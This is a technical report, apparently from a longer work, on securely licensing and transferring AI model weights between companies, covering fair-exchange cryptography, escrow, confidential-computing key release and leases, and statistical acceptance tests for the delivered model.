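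The licensee decrypts the sequence and recalculates every gate. If the developer sent the wrong file, at least one gate's stated result must be false, because correct calculations on the wrong file would not produce the agreed root. As proof of misbehaviour, the licensee sends the contract the inputs and output of one such gate, with Merkle proofs that they belong to the sequence. The contract decrypts these few values, recalculates the gate, and returns the fee if the result is wrong. If no valid complaint arrives in time, the contract pays the developer.

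A dispute over a terabyte can therefore be settled by checking a single hash. If the circuit works on 32-byte values, the example model contains about 31 billion of them, and each Merkle proof takes 36 hashes, or a little over a kilobyte. However, the developer also has to send the results of all the gates, which add up to roughly another terabyte. Larger pieces at the bottom of the tree would reduce this extra data, but the licensee would then have to submit more data in a dispute. *OptiSwap* (Eckey, Faust and Schlosser, 2019) presents a successor with almost no extra data to transfer. It also protects against a party that forces an honest opponent into disputes just to make it pay transaction fees.

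Khabbazian points out that FairSwap requires both sides to stay responsive throughout the complaint period. The period must be long enough for the licensee to decrypt and hash a terabyte. If the licensee's network is down throughout the period, it loses its right to a refund even if the file is worthless. Meanwhile, the developer has already revealed the key and must wait for its money.

### When a dispute exposes the goods

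Data sent to a smart contract is public, so proving misbehaviour to it publishes part of the file. Avizheh and colleagues calculate that a complaint reveals data at least twice as long as a gate's input, or at least 64 bytes when inputs are 32 bytes.

A dishonest buyer could exploit the complaint process. After receiving what it ordered, the buyer privately demands a lower price and threatens to file a groundless complaint if the seller refuses. The buyer would lose the complaint, but filing it would make part of the confidential file public, and the buyer can choose the most sensitive part. Leaking that part through the protocol is also legally safer than posting it online, because the protocol allows buyers to file complaints.

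This threat is weaker for weights than for medical records, for example, because the 64 bytes hold only 64 of the model's trillion parameters, which are useless on their own. But a delivery also contains configuration files and code, a short passage of which may be more revealing, and bigger gates would expose more data.

Some licensees may worry more about a dishonest seller. Avizheh and colleagues describe one who delivers a defective file containing the buyer's identity. The buyer can get its money back only by filing a complaint that may reveal its name and what it was buying, so a government laboratory might give up the fee rather than complain.

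Their remedy is to mix random values into the circuit so that the values in a complaint reveal nothing about the file. The buyer and seller both derive the random values from a secret that they share with each other but not with the contract. This makes the circuit larger and requires expressing the calculation as additions and multiplications, which works poorly for ordinary hash functions. They also suggest fining buyers for false complaints, which would deter the blackmailer but not protect a buyer from a dishonest seller.

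### Fair Data Exchange

Tas, Seres and colleagues (2024) introduced Fair Data Exchange, which lets the licensee check the encrypted file before it pays and so needs no complaint period. The developer proves that the key fits the file, as in a zero-knowledge contingent payment, but the proof is designed around a particular kind of commitment and encryption.

The commitment treats the file as a list of numbers of about 32 bytes each. The developer finds a polynomial φ that passes through all of them, so that φ(0) is the first number, φ(1) the second, and so on. The commitment is

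*C* = *g*^φ(τ),

where *g* is a fixed element of a mathematical group and τ is a secret number that nobody should know. The developer can compute *C* without τ, because the people who set up the system published *g*^τ, *g*^(τ²) and further powers. To prove that the number at position *i* is φ(*i*), it uses the fact that φ(*X*) − φ(*i*) divides evenly by *X* − *i* only if the stated value is right. The proof is a single group element, however large the file. Anyone who knew τ could forge such proofs, so the setup has to destroy it.

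The exchange then takes these steps:

1. The developer chooses a secret key *sk* and publishes *vk* = *h*^*sk* in a smart contract, where *h* is another fixed group element, together with the price.
2. It sends the licensee the encrypted numbers and a proof that each one, when decrypted with the key behind *vk*, gives the value fixed by *C*.
3. The licensee checks the proof and locks the fee in the contract.
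4. The developer claims the fee by publishing *sk*, and the contract checks that *h*^*sk* equals *vk*.
5. The licensee reads *sk* from the blockchain and decrypts the file. If the developer has published nothing by the deadline, the licensee takes its money back.

The licensee still needs to know that *C* belongs to the right model. It cannot compute *C* without the readable file, so the contract must name *C* alongside the manifest's hash, and someone who has seen the weights must vouch that the two match. The protocol ensures only that the licensee receives the file *C* commits to in exchange for payment, even if that file is worthless.

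To make the proof possible, one version of the protocol uses a form of ElGamal encryption that puts each number *x* in an exponent. Decrypting with the licensee's key gives *g*^*x* rather than *x*, and the licensee then has to find *x* by trial or in a table, which is feasible only if *x* is small. The developer therefore cuts the data into small chunks and encrypts each one separately, which makes the encrypted file much larger than the original. The other version uses Paillier encryption, which also makes the file larger.

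This overhead is more tolerable in the setting the designers had in mind. In *New paper alert*, a16z crypto, which was involved in the work, discusses blockchain data that network members may delete after about 18 days, and suggests they might keep it longer if they could sell it. On Ethereum, a major blockchain, this data comes in blocks of 128 KiB.

### What the proofs cost for a terabyte

Khabbazian reports that the 2024 design needs over 40 seconds to generate the proof for 128 KiB and about 34 seconds to check it. For 128 MiB, he estimates by extrapolation that generating the proof would take roughly 11 hours and checking it over 9 hours. The example model is about 7.6 million times the size of a 128 KiB block. At the same rate, the developer would need almost ten years to generate the proof and the licensee more than eight to check it. If the work can be split evenly across machines,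 a thousand of them could generate the proof in three and a half days, which might be acceptable for a large sale. But the encrypted file would be 10 to 50 times the size of the original, so the parties would have to transfer 10 to 50 TB.

Committing to the whole terabyte with one polynomial would require about 31 billion published powers of *g*. At 48 bytes each, these would take up 1.5 TB, more than the model itself. The developer could instead use many smaller polynomials, with a commitment for each.

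Khabbazian's faster design gets rid of most of the expensive encryption. It extends the file with extra points on the same polynomial, a technique called Reed–Solomon coding, which lets the licensee repair a limited number of false values. It then hides every value *i* with a cheap mask made from a hash,

*ct*(*i*) = φ(*i*) + H(*sk*, *i*),

and applies ElGamal encryption only to a random sample. A general-purpose zero-knowledge proof shows that the masked and the ElGamal versions of the sampled values agree. The sample positions come from a hash of the commitment and the masked file, so the developer cannot know them while it is preparing the file.

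Sampling works here, though it was a poor way to check a delivered file, because the code can repair a single false value that the sample would probably miss. To cheat, a developer would have to corrupt more values than the code can repair, and a random sample almost certainly catches corruption on that scale. The sample size is λ/(β − 1), rounded up, where λ is the security level, typically 128, and β is the size of the extended file relative to the original. At that security level, doubling the file requires 128 samples and extending it by a tenth requires 1,280, regardless of the file's original size.

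Khabbazian puts the bandwidth at about twice that of the plain file and claims near-plaintext performance even for multi-gigabyte files. A follow-up, *Efficient Fair Data Exchange without In-Circuit Public-Key Operations* (Kim, Kim and Oh, 2026), measured the sampled-ElGamal approach that Khabbazian's design uses. For a 2 MiB file extended by about a tenth, the sender needed 179.6 seconds. At Khabbazian's rate, the 2024 design would take about 640 seconds for the same file, though on different hardware. Sampling brings only a modest gain at this size because the general-purpose proof is slow even for a small file.

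Kim and colleagues removed the ElGamal encryption and checked the sampled values directly against the polynomial commitment. This left only simple arithmetic for the general-purpose proof and cut the sender's time to 2.75 seconds. The encrypted file stayed at about 1.1 times the size of the original, and the seller's fee for collecting the payment on an Ethereum-type blockchain fell by a factor of 31.

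Neither Khabbazian nor Kim and colleagues report a result for a file near a terabyte. The example model is about 477,000 times the size of that 2 MiB file. Multiplying the smaller file's time by that ratio would give 15 days, which is probably far too pessimistic because the sampled part of the work stays the same size. But the work and memory needed to compute the commitment and the extra points do grow with the file. A developer that wanted to sell weights this way would have to test the method at that size itself.

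Khabbazian also adapts the protocol to the Lightning Network, a system for fast Bitcoin payments, which lowers the transaction fee from about $10 to under a cent. The saving matters for selling songs or small datasets, but it is too small to matter in a sale of frontier weights.

### Instalments, bank escrow and letters of credit

Companies dealt with distrust long before blockchains. The simplest method is to pay in instalments, which limits what either side can lose at any one time. Instalments offer less protection for an encrypted model, because the licensee gets almost all of the value at once, when it receives the key. Suppose it pays a quarter of the fee on signing, a quarter when the encrypted copy arrives, and half after decryption. Until the key arrives, it has paid half the fee for a terabyte of unreadable data. It then has the entire model and still owes the other half. Whatever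 the split, the licensee risks the part it pays before getting the key, and the developer risks the rest.

The licensee could instead receive and pay for the model one piece at a time. *FileBounty* does this for ordinary files, so that a cheated party loses at most one piece. But Khabbazian notes that it assumes part of a file is worth a proportional part of the price. A licensee with 61 of the example's 62 weight files does not have 98 percent of a working model, and the developer could demand more money before sending the last one. The licensee might also stop paying near the end if it could train a replacement for the missing part more cheaply. Instalments work better when the developer still has something valuable to deliver, such as new versions over several years. The developer can then stop sending updates if the licensee stops paying, although the licensee keeps the weights it already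 has.

Another approach makes cheating expensive for both sides. In NashX, a Bitcoin scheme that *FileBounty* describes, each party deposits more than the price, and a default can destroy all the deposits. A party willing to lose its own deposit can therefore extort the other by threatening to default. Few companies would want to deposit more than the price of a frontier model on those terms.

Bank escrow uses an active trustee: the licensee pays the fee to a bank, which passes it to the developer when it receives the agreed evidence. A bank cannot judge a model, but Pagnia and colleagues observe that one trustee can handle the exchange while another checks the goods. An auditor could inspect the weights, watch the developer encrypt them, and certify the hashes of the encrypted copy and of the key. The developer would then send the 32-byte key to the bank, which would compare the key's hash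 with the certified one. If the hashes match, the bank would pay the developer and forward the key to the licensee. The bank cannot read the weights because it never holds the encrypted copy.

Without the auditor, the same arrangement resembles FairSwap with a bank in place of the smart contract. The developer signs the Merkle roots of the readable and the encrypted files. If the decrypted files are wrong, the licensee can prove it to an arbitrator with one piece of the files, its Merkle proofs and the key. The hearing can be private, so no part of the model has to become public.

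A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller that presents specified documents. The developer no longer depends on the licensee's willingness or ability to pay, which is valuable if the licensee is a young company or is based in another country. The bank examines only the documents, not the goods, so a developer that can produce every document by itself can get paid for a worthless file. The required documents should not include a receipt for the decrypted files, because the licensee could refuse to sign it. A sensible list would include the licensee's receipt for the encrypted copy and an independent party's certificate that it has checked the key and delivered it to the licensee.

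These arrangements depend on courts as well as banks, so in principle they offer weaker protection. Pagnia and colleagues rank guarantees of fairness from F6, where the system always ensures a fair result, down to F0, where there is no guarantee. Remedies that require a lawsuit rank from F3 to F1, with F1 covering cases where the injured party can get only compensation. They note that lawsuits are expensive and their outcomes uncertain. Still, the parties to a frontier licence know each other's names, have assets that a court can seize, and will probably want to do business again. The blockchain protocols are designed for strangers who lack these assurances.

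No frontier developer appears to have announced using one of these cryptographic protocols to transfer weights. Khabbazian lists proprietary machine-learning weights among the goods the protocols could be used to sell, and a16z crypto points to open-source code for the 2024 design. For a large sale today, an encrypted copy, signed hashes and a bank that releases the payment in exchange for the decryption key would give most of the same protection, without the parties having to generate a proof about every byte of a terabyte of weights.

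## Releasing the decryption key only to verified hardware

Every exchange described so far ends with the licensee holding the decryption key. The developer can instead send the key to a trusted execution environment on the licensee's premises, so that the licensee can run the model but not copy its weights.

The developer then needs evidence about a machine it can't see, in a building it doesn't control. NVIDIA describes its design for this in *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, last updated in June 2026. The chapter *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the order of events.

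### From encrypted weights to a running model

The developer first builds a guest image, the complete contents of a virtual machine: an operating system, the inference code and a small program that collects evidence. It signs the image, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy listing the hardware, firmware and software that may receive the key. It then loads the key and the policy into a key management system (KMS) at the licensee's site. Encryption makes the weights unusable to someone who copies the licensee's disks. Fixing the image in advance stops the operator from substituting inference code that writes the weights to a file.

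Attestation can show only that the approved image is running, so it does not detect mistakes in the image itself. If the image contains a remote login or a debugging tool, the operator can use it to read the weights, and every check will still pass. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* makes the developer responsible for securing the image. In the configuration NVIDIA tested, the guest operating system is a minimal version of Ubuntu with remote login turned off.

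Next, the operator sets up the firmware and the host operating system, switches the graphics processors (GPUs) to their confidential mode, assigns them to the virtual machine and starts the virtual machine. The main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so an administrator who copies that memory from outside sees only encrypted data. The host has no NVIDIA driver, because the GPUs connect directly to the virtual machine.

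The developer still has no proof that the operator did any of this. A program called the verifier therefore sends the virtual machine a fresh random value, called a nonce, and the machine must return signed evidence that includes it. Without the nonce, an operator could record the response of a correctly configured machine and replay it later from a machine with its protections turned off.

The evidence consists mainly of measurements, which are hashes of the software that the machine loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a common way of taking them, called measured boot, which covers the earliest startup code, the operating system and the application. Each stage hashes the next one before running it. A protected register then combines that hash, *m*, with its own current value, *r*:

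*r*(new) = H(*r*, *m*).

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so if someone has altered an early component, the final value will be wrong whatever the later components do. The hardware signs this value together with the nonce.

NVIDIA's design requires evidence from both the main processor and the GPUs. If it required evidence only from the processor, a properly protected virtual machine might pass the weights to a GPU running in its ordinary mode, where they would lose their protection.

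The verifier checks the evidence against the policy and against reference values, which are the measurements the developer expects. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and GPUs in the wrong state. Outdated firmware may have a known flaw, and a revoked certificate may belong to a chip whose signing key has leaked. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* says that even a virtual machine with a different number of processors from the approved build should not get the key.

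If the evidence passes, the key broker confirms who is asking and sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel. That channel has to end inside the machine that produced the evidence. Otherwise an operator with two machines could use the properly configured one to pass the check and have the key delivered to the other. To prevent this, the virtual machine usually creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed evidence. The broker encrypts the model key with that public key, so only the machine that passed the check can decrypt it.

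The virtual machine now decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests. How the weights get to the GPU depends on the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one arrangement in which the main processor decrypts them in its protected environment and encrypts them again for the GPU. In another, only the GPU can obtain the key, and the main processor forwards encrypted data it cannot read. The developer then has to trust less software, because only the GPU handles readable weights.

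The system must also fail closed, withholding the key if any piece of evidence is missing or doesn't match. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the operator should log attestations and key releases, without recording prompts, answers, weights or keys. The log would be useful if the licensee later claimed it had never received a working key.

The parties can rehearse this process with a worthless sample key before the developer loads the real one. NVIDIA recommends checking that an approved machine receives the sample key, then testing failure cases: starting an unapproved image, taking a GPU out of confidential mode, letting certificates expire, and trying to log in or copy the memory. Each attempt should fail and leave a record of the reason. The licensee has to test the model's quality separately, inside the protected hardware.

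### Who controls the broker

None of this protects the developer if the licensee can change what the verifier accepts. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version of the design for Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of servers. The broker forwards the evidence to an attestation service, which gets its reference values from another service. Evidence about particular chips can also go to checking services at NVIDIA or Intel. If everything matches, the broker issues a token that the virtual machine exchanges for the key. Anyone who could add an entry to the reference values could get their own image approved, so that list needs as much protection as the key.

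In the tested version for virtual machines, the security company Fortanix provides one product that verifies machines and another that stores keys. Customers can use them as an online service or install them on their own premises. NVIDIA gives the developer control of the key policy and gives the licensee control of the infrastructure and its availability.

A developer that keeps its key in the licensee's building has to prevent the licensee from taking it. The Kubernetes edition of NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses open-source software for every part except the key vault, which must be backed by hardware. A hardware security module (HSM), for instance, can use a key without revealing it to the administrator who maintains the device. The developer also has to make sure that the licensee's administrators cannot edit the release policy, because even a secure vault will release its key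 if the policy permits it.

The licensee also takes a risk when it feeds sensitive data to a sealed program that someone else wrote, because the program could send that data back to the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting the owner of the data verify the program and audit where the data goes. An independent auditor could read the source code, build the image from it, and confirm that the result has the approved measurement. The licensee can also block all outgoing connections except those the system needs. In the configuration that NVIDIA tested, the permitted connections go to the two Fortanix services and to approved addresses for files and applications. A firewall cannot inspect the contents of an encrypted connection to a permitted address, though, so a licensee with very sensitive data would do better to host the services on its own premises.

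### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

NVIDIA's design covers only its own GPUs and leaves the parties to work out how to express the developer's conditions. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in protected hardware, released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed common format for those conditions. Unlike the manifest described earlier, which lists files and their hashes, this one specifies when the files may be decrypted. OPAQUE calls it an open standard, but it is still a developer preview, with a specification, a Python toolkit and a set of tests.

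According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the developer signs conditions for when and where the weights may be decrypted, and can withdraw access later if those conditions change. The conditions can require evidence from the GPU as well as from the main processor. OPAQUE intends its format for customers that insist on running a model on infrastructure they control, including cloud services that keep everything within one country. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, said the format "protects the model from the customer," whereas confidential computing usually protects the customer's data.

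The exchange works much like NVIDIA's. The signed evidence applies to a single launch of the program, and the broker encrypts the model key so that only that launch can decrypt it.

The public test suite contains 91 checks in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. A company that writes its own broker can use them to find errors in its logic, such as releasing a key despite a mismatch. But all the checks use synthetic evidence signed with made-up certificates, and none covers the cryptographic verification of GPUs, so a broker could pass all 91 and still accept a forged GPU certificate. The introductory demonstration is further from real use. It runs the broker and the model's program in a single ordinary Python process, with a placeholder key and no protected memory.

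OPAQUE reports that it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. This is better evidence that the protocol works with real chips than the test suite is, but it comes from the company that designed the protocol and applies only to those machines. OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of the toolkit gave identical output across 5,948 files. That helps anyone checking that the toolkit matches its published source, but it does not show whether the hardware is secure. Help Net Security points out that a developer still needs a separate test on the machine it plans to use.

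### Leases and revocation

A broker cannot remove a key from a machine after releasing it. In NVIDIA's design, if the developer disables the key, decryption fails the next time the virtual machine starts. A model may run for months without a restart, so a licensee that has stopped paying could keep using it until a power cut or a software update forced one.

A lease closes this gap. The broker releases the key for a limited period, and the program must renew the lease before the period ends or shut down. Deleting the key alone would leave readable weights in the GPUs' memory, so the program must also stop answering requests and erase the weights. The developer can rely on this behaviour because it wrote the image, and a licensee that removed the shutdown code would change the measurement and fail attestation.

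If the lease lasts *L* hours and the program renews it every *R* hours, a revocation takes effect within *R* hours while the connection is working. A licensee that sees the revocation coming can cut the connection, but the model will still stop within *L* hours. If the broker breaks down, the licensee has at least *L* − *R* hours before it loses service. With a 72-hour lease renewed every 6 hours, these three periods are 6, 72 and 66 hours.

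The program also needs a clock that the licensee cannot turn back. Otherwise, the licensee could extend a 72-hour lease indefinitely.

Revocation can happen even when nobody has misbehaved. A chip maker may revoke certificates after somebody discovers a flaw, or the operator may install new firmware whose measurement is not on the approved list. NVIDIA advises operators to prepare for such changes, as well as for restarts, expired certificates and emergency shutdowns of key release. If the licensee updates its firmware on Friday and the developer does not approve the new measurement until Monday, the model may be unavailable all weekend. The contract should therefore set a deadline for the developer to test and approve security updates, so that the licensee does not have to delay them to keep the model running.

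Routine key rotation is easy if the KMS keeps the model key wrapped, meaning encrypted with another key, because the KMS can replace the outer key by re-encrypting only the 32-byte model key. Replacing the outer key does not help if the model key itself has leaked, because the leaked key still decrypts every existing copy of the encrypted weights. The developer can encrypt the terabyte of weights again with a new key and resend it, but cannot make the copies a thief already has unreadable.

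### When the site is offline or the broker fails

A licensee without leases will notice a failed broker only when something restarts. According to NVIDIA, the model should then fail to start and the operator should get a specific error message. The worst case is an event that stops the GPUs and the KMS together, such as a power cut in a building that houses both. After the power returns, no model can start until the KMS does. For production use at a customer's site, NVIDIA calls for a high-availability setup of the Fortanix services, so that another copy can take over when one fails.

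Sites that are deliberately kept off the internet can still use attestation if the KMS is on the premises and the verifier has its own copy of the data it needs. NVIDIA notes that reference data for the GPUs must be available when attestation takes place, and tells operators of isolated sites to store it in advance. The copy must then be kept current. A licensee in charge of the list of revoked certificates could fail to update it, and the verifier would continue to accept a chip whose certificate had since been revoked. Signed lists with an expiry date prevent this, but they require regular deliveries to the site.

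An isolated site also can't receive a revocation. The developer can load a policy into the KMS that expires after, say, 90 days, and send a signed renewal by courier. A licensee that breaches its contract might therefore keep access to the model for almost three months. If the licensee will not accept any expiry date, the developer has to give up the ability to cut off access remotely.

A developer may need to cut off a licensee quickly because the licensee has stopped paying or resold access to the model, or because a newly discovered flaw might expose the weights on the licensee's hardware. But the licensee may have built a hospital system or a factory around the model, and could lose service because of a billing error, a change in the developer's policy, or the developer's bankruptcy. NVIDIA's division of responsibilities assigns control of availability to the licensee, but this does not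 settle the conflict, because whoever controls the key policy decides whether the model can start.

The right length for a lease depends mostly on the reason for ending it. If the licensee has merely failed to pay, the weights stay protected, and a delay of a few weeks costs the developer some unpaid use. An early cutoff could cost the licensee far more, so a long lease and a notice period seem fair for commercial disputes. A flaw in the hardware is more urgent, because the weights might leak within hours and nobody can take them back. For such flaws, the developer could reasonably demand a narrowly defined contractual right to stop the model immediately, provided that an outside expert can review the decision afterwards.

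Under this compromise, a licensee that wants to exploit the flaw can disconnect the machine and use the time left on a long lease. A developer worried about this has to offer shorter leases and compensate with more reliable brokers. It could run several brokers in different places, or let an independent company operate one. The independent company's broker would also remain available if the developer went bankrupt, as would a key split among several custodians.

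### Speed and capacity

NVIDIA advertises that a protected system achieves up to 98 percent of the performance of an unprotected one. In that best case, a licensee would need 50 protected machines to do the work of 49 unprotected ones. NVIDIA says results depend on the workload, platform and configuration, so the licensee should measure the slowdown with its own requests before committing to a number of machines.

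Much of the slowdown comes from moving data between the main processor and the GPU. In many confidential systems, the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so the processor encrypts the data and copies it to a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it. NVIDIA's operations guide recommends a recent version of the encryption library OpenSSL because it speeds up this step.

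For a language model, the effect should be most noticeable at startup. If the processor can encrypt 10 GB a second, sending the example's terabyte to the GPUs takes at least 100 seconds. Afterwards the weights stay in the GPUs' memory and only text passes through the buffer. A thousand tokens stored as 4-byte integers take up only 4 KB. The effect would be larger for systems that keep part of the model in ordinary memory and load it when needed, because they constantly send weights through the buffer.

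Capacity may be a bigger obstacle than speed. NVIDIA's release notes for its Hopper chips, which include the H100, describe a confidential mode that allows each virtual machine only one GPU, a limit NVIDIA called temporary. No single Hopper GPU can hold the example model, so the licensee needs a mode that protects several together. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the first general release of the Kubernetes version, the H100 has such a mode.

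NVIDIA tested the Fortanix system on a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, which have about 816 GB of memory in total. The example's 1 TB of weights would not fit, but a 4-bit version of about 500 GB would. Eight H200 GPUs have 1,128 GB, which leaves 128 GB for the text that the model is processing and everything else. If the licensee spreads the model over two servers, the weights or intermediate results have to travel between them. NVIDIA's protection for Kubernetes does not cover connections between applications, so the developer's software has to encrypt that traffic. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs and the links between them, which would be more than enough for this model.

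There are also smaller drawbacks. Before version 10.1, QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machines, required the host to have twice as much memory as its virtual machines could use. The tested server runs version 9.2.1 and has about 1.5 TB of memory, so its virtual machines could use roughly half of that. Some functions of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, do not work in confidential mode, so a developer that has tuned its inference code for ordinary GPUs may have to rewrite parts of it.

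### Companies that use it

NVIDIA reports that Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, use its protected Blackwell GPUs to guard proprietary weights and customers' data in Dell's on-premises AI systems. As in the transfers this report covers, one company's weights are on hardware that another company runs. NVIDIA also reports that Deepgram, which makes speech models, works with Fortanix to keep its weights and its customers' recordings encrypted while the model is in use at regulated companies. These examples show that developers are willing to deliver valuable weights this way, but NVIDIA describes them only briefly and does not say who controls the keys or how quickly a developer can withdraw them.

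Apple also plans to use NVIDIA's protected GPUs for its Private Cloud Compute service. That service handles requests from Apple's own users, so the plan is little evidence about licensing.

NVIDIA also offers "confidential bare metal", in which the developer operates dedicated machines at the customer's site and verifies them itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the licensee's staff to configure the firmware and start the right image. But the licensee has to let another company run computers in its building, which a bank or defence ministry may find hard to accept.

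### What the hardware cannot guarantee

A developer that uses this system no longer has to trust the licensee's administrators, but it has to trust the chipmaker, which designed the protected memory, wrote the firmware and installed the signing keys. If the attestation service passes GPU evidence to NVIDIA for checking, NVIDIA also verifies its own product. The developer could run its own verifier with stored reference data, but the certificates behind the evidence would still come from NVIDIA.

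Outsiders can only partly assess how well the chips work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's GPU protection, calls it a major step towards secure AI. The study also concludes that the system protects bulk data, but not always the information surrounding it. Weights are bulk data, so this is reassuring. But the study adds that the system's proprietary components make independent analysis difficult, and a developer about to entrust a model worth billions to the hardware can't have its own experts examine all of it.

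Attestation confirms that the inference server software is what the developer chose, but a bug in the server could still let a carefully written request read memory it should not. NVIDIA lists such bugs among the risks that its Kubernetes design does not address. The design also does not stop the operator from shutting the model down, which is mainly a problem for licensees that rent their servers.

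A licensee could also collect millions of the model's answers and use them to train a competing model, without seeing the weights. A developer running the model on its own servers might notice the unusual pattern of requests, but this design deliberately hides requests from the developer. The developer could build a limit on the number of requests into the image if the licensee agrees.

Researchers have documented practical physical attacks on confidential computing chips. OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem and refers its users to that research. The Weight Custody Manifest has no defence against evidence forged with a stolen signing key, because the signature is valid.

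Physical attacks are a greater concern in licensing than in ordinary cloud computing, where the customer worries about a dishonest technician getting a few minutes alone with a server. A licensee owns the server, can keep it in a locked room for years, and may gain more from the weights than it paid for the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic relay RAND's conditions for using this technology against the most capable attackers, including states. The hardware must resist physical attacks, the code inside must be fixed in advance and audited, and the key that encrypts the weights must be created and stored inside the protected environment. NVIDIA's sequence does not meet the last condition, because the developer encrypts the weights itself and then loads the key into a separate KMS.

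The remaining risk may be acceptable if the licensee has a reputation to lose, because an attack would take skill and would be hard to explain if discovered. A developer that fears a hostile government, or a licensee under that government's control, could insist on placing the machines in a data centre that neither of them runs. The licensee would then have to send its data to someone else's building, which is often what it wanted to avoid by asking for the weights.

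## Checking that the model is the one promised

A matching hash shows that the licensee has the bytes named in the contract, but the model may still fall short of what the licensee expected. A licensee about to pay a large fee may want proof of four separate claims: the model reaches the scores the developer stated, it is the model the developer demonstrated, the developer trained it as stated, and it has no hidden behaviour.

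Running the model on test items measures its score, with a margin of error that shrinks as the number of items grows. If the demonstration ran on protected hardware that recorded the hash of the weights, the licensee can compare that hash with the one for its own files to check whether the weights are exactly the same. If the demonstration ran on ordinary servers, the licensee has to compare the answers of the demonstrated and delivered models. Little can be learned from the finished weights about how the developer produced them, so checking a claim about training depends on records that the developer kept during training. No test can prove that a model has no hidden behaviour, so the licensee can only search for it and limit the harm it could do.

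### Designing an acceptance test

An acceptance test is an agreed test that the delivered model must pass before the licensee has to pay. If the developer knows the test items in advance, it can train the model on them, so the licensee or a third party should keep them secret. But a licensee that writes the items alone can avoid the fee by making them impossibly hard.

*Trustless Machine Learning Contracts* (Kurtulmus and Daniel, 2018) addresses this problem with DanKu, a blockchain protocol in which an organiser offers a reward for the best model trained on its data. The organiser first publishes a commitment to each small group of data, and a random draw then splits the groups between training and testing. With 20 groups, an organiser that tried to steer the draw would have about a 0.1 percent chance of getting the split it wanted. The parties to a licence can adapt this method by having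 an auditor assemble several thousand items, show each side a few examples and publish a hash of the whole set. Once the developer has committed to its final weights, a random draw picks the items for the test.

The contract also has to specify the inference software, the chat template, the temperature (which controls how random the choice of each token is), the maximum answer length and the scoring program. For models that reason before they answer, it should also specify the reasoning effort. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested an audit meant to catch substituted models. The audit flagged a different model 78 percent of the time, but it also flagged the same model 61 percent of the time when only the reasoning effort had changed.

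Even with identical settings, the test should count correct answers and allow a tolerance rather than require identical answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran two open models on their own machines and through commercial services, always choosing the most likely next token. Over 100 queries, the outputs never matched exactly. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and on what else they are processing, and the order slightly changes the rounding. One early difference can change the rest of an answer.

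Suppose the developer promises a score of 80 percent and an auditor draws 1,000 items at random from a large pool. A model that would answer exactly 80 percent of the pool correctly will score a little more or less on the 1,000 items, depending on the draw. The standard deviation is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126,

or about 1.3 percentage points. In 95 percent of draws, the score will fall within 1.96 standard deviations of 80 percent, which gives a range from about 77.5 to 82.5 percent.

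With a pass mark of 80 percent, an honest developer would therefore fail nearly half the time. Lowering the pass mark to 77.5 percent would cut that to about 2 percent, but it would also give the licensee less protection. A model with a true score of 75 percent would pass only about 4 percent of the time, but one at 78 percent would pass two times in three. To detect a two-point shortfall reliably, the licensee needs a longer test. With about 6,100 items, the range narrows to one point on either side, and a model at 78 percent would reach a pass mark of 79 percent only about 3 percent of the time.

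Repeated attempts weaken the test, so the contract should limit them. A model with a true score of 77.5 percent passes the 1,000-item version about half the time, but if the developer is allowed three attempts with fresh items, the model will pass at least once almost nine times in ten.

An auditor can compare the demonstrated model and the delivered model more precisely by testing both on the same 1,000 items, because an unusually hard sample then lowers both scores. Suppose that on 60 of the items, one model is right and the other is wrong. If chance alone decides which model gets each of those items right, the gap between their scores will stay within about 1.5 percentage points in 95 percent of cases. A larger gap is a reason to investigate.

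The test also needs a deadline and a default outcome if it is missed. In DanKu, an organiser cannot avoid paying by failing to reveal its test data in time, because the contract then evaluates the models on the training data. A licence could treat the model as accepted if nobody has reported a result within, say, ten working days of the key's release. The auditor should run or watch the test so that the licensee cannot report a false failure. The licence would set out what the licensee may claim after a real failure.

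Test scores are a poor way to find out whether the developer has compressed the model further than it promised. Cai and colleagues compared full-precision models with 8-bit versions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 78.2 percent at full precision and 77.8 percent at 8 bits. On a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, at 33.2 percent against 29.6. Reducing the sampling error to the size of the MMLU difference would take around 60,000 test items.

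### Testing before the licensee can read the weights

The acceptance test described so far runs on weights that somebody has already decrypted. Developers would rather have the licensee commit to paying before decryption, but licensees would rather see a score before they commit.

Sellers of data have an easier answer. Karapapas, Pittaras and colleagues, in *Towards Probabilistic Semantic Assurance in Decentralized Data Exchange*, let a buyer decrypt a random sample of the pieces and inspect them before it approves the payment. A random hundredth of a model's weights is just a list of numbers, and nobody could judge the model from it. The licensee needs answers from the whole model, and there are five ways to get them:

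| Method | Who can see the test items | Does the licensee know which model answered? | Main obstacle for the example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | The developer | No | The developer can use another model |
| Protected hardware | Only the approved program, if the items arrive encrypted | Yes | The parties must trust the chipmaker |
| Encrypted computation | Only the licensee | Only after delivery | Speed |
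| Smart contract | Everyone | Yes | The weights become public |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer | Yes | Computing time |

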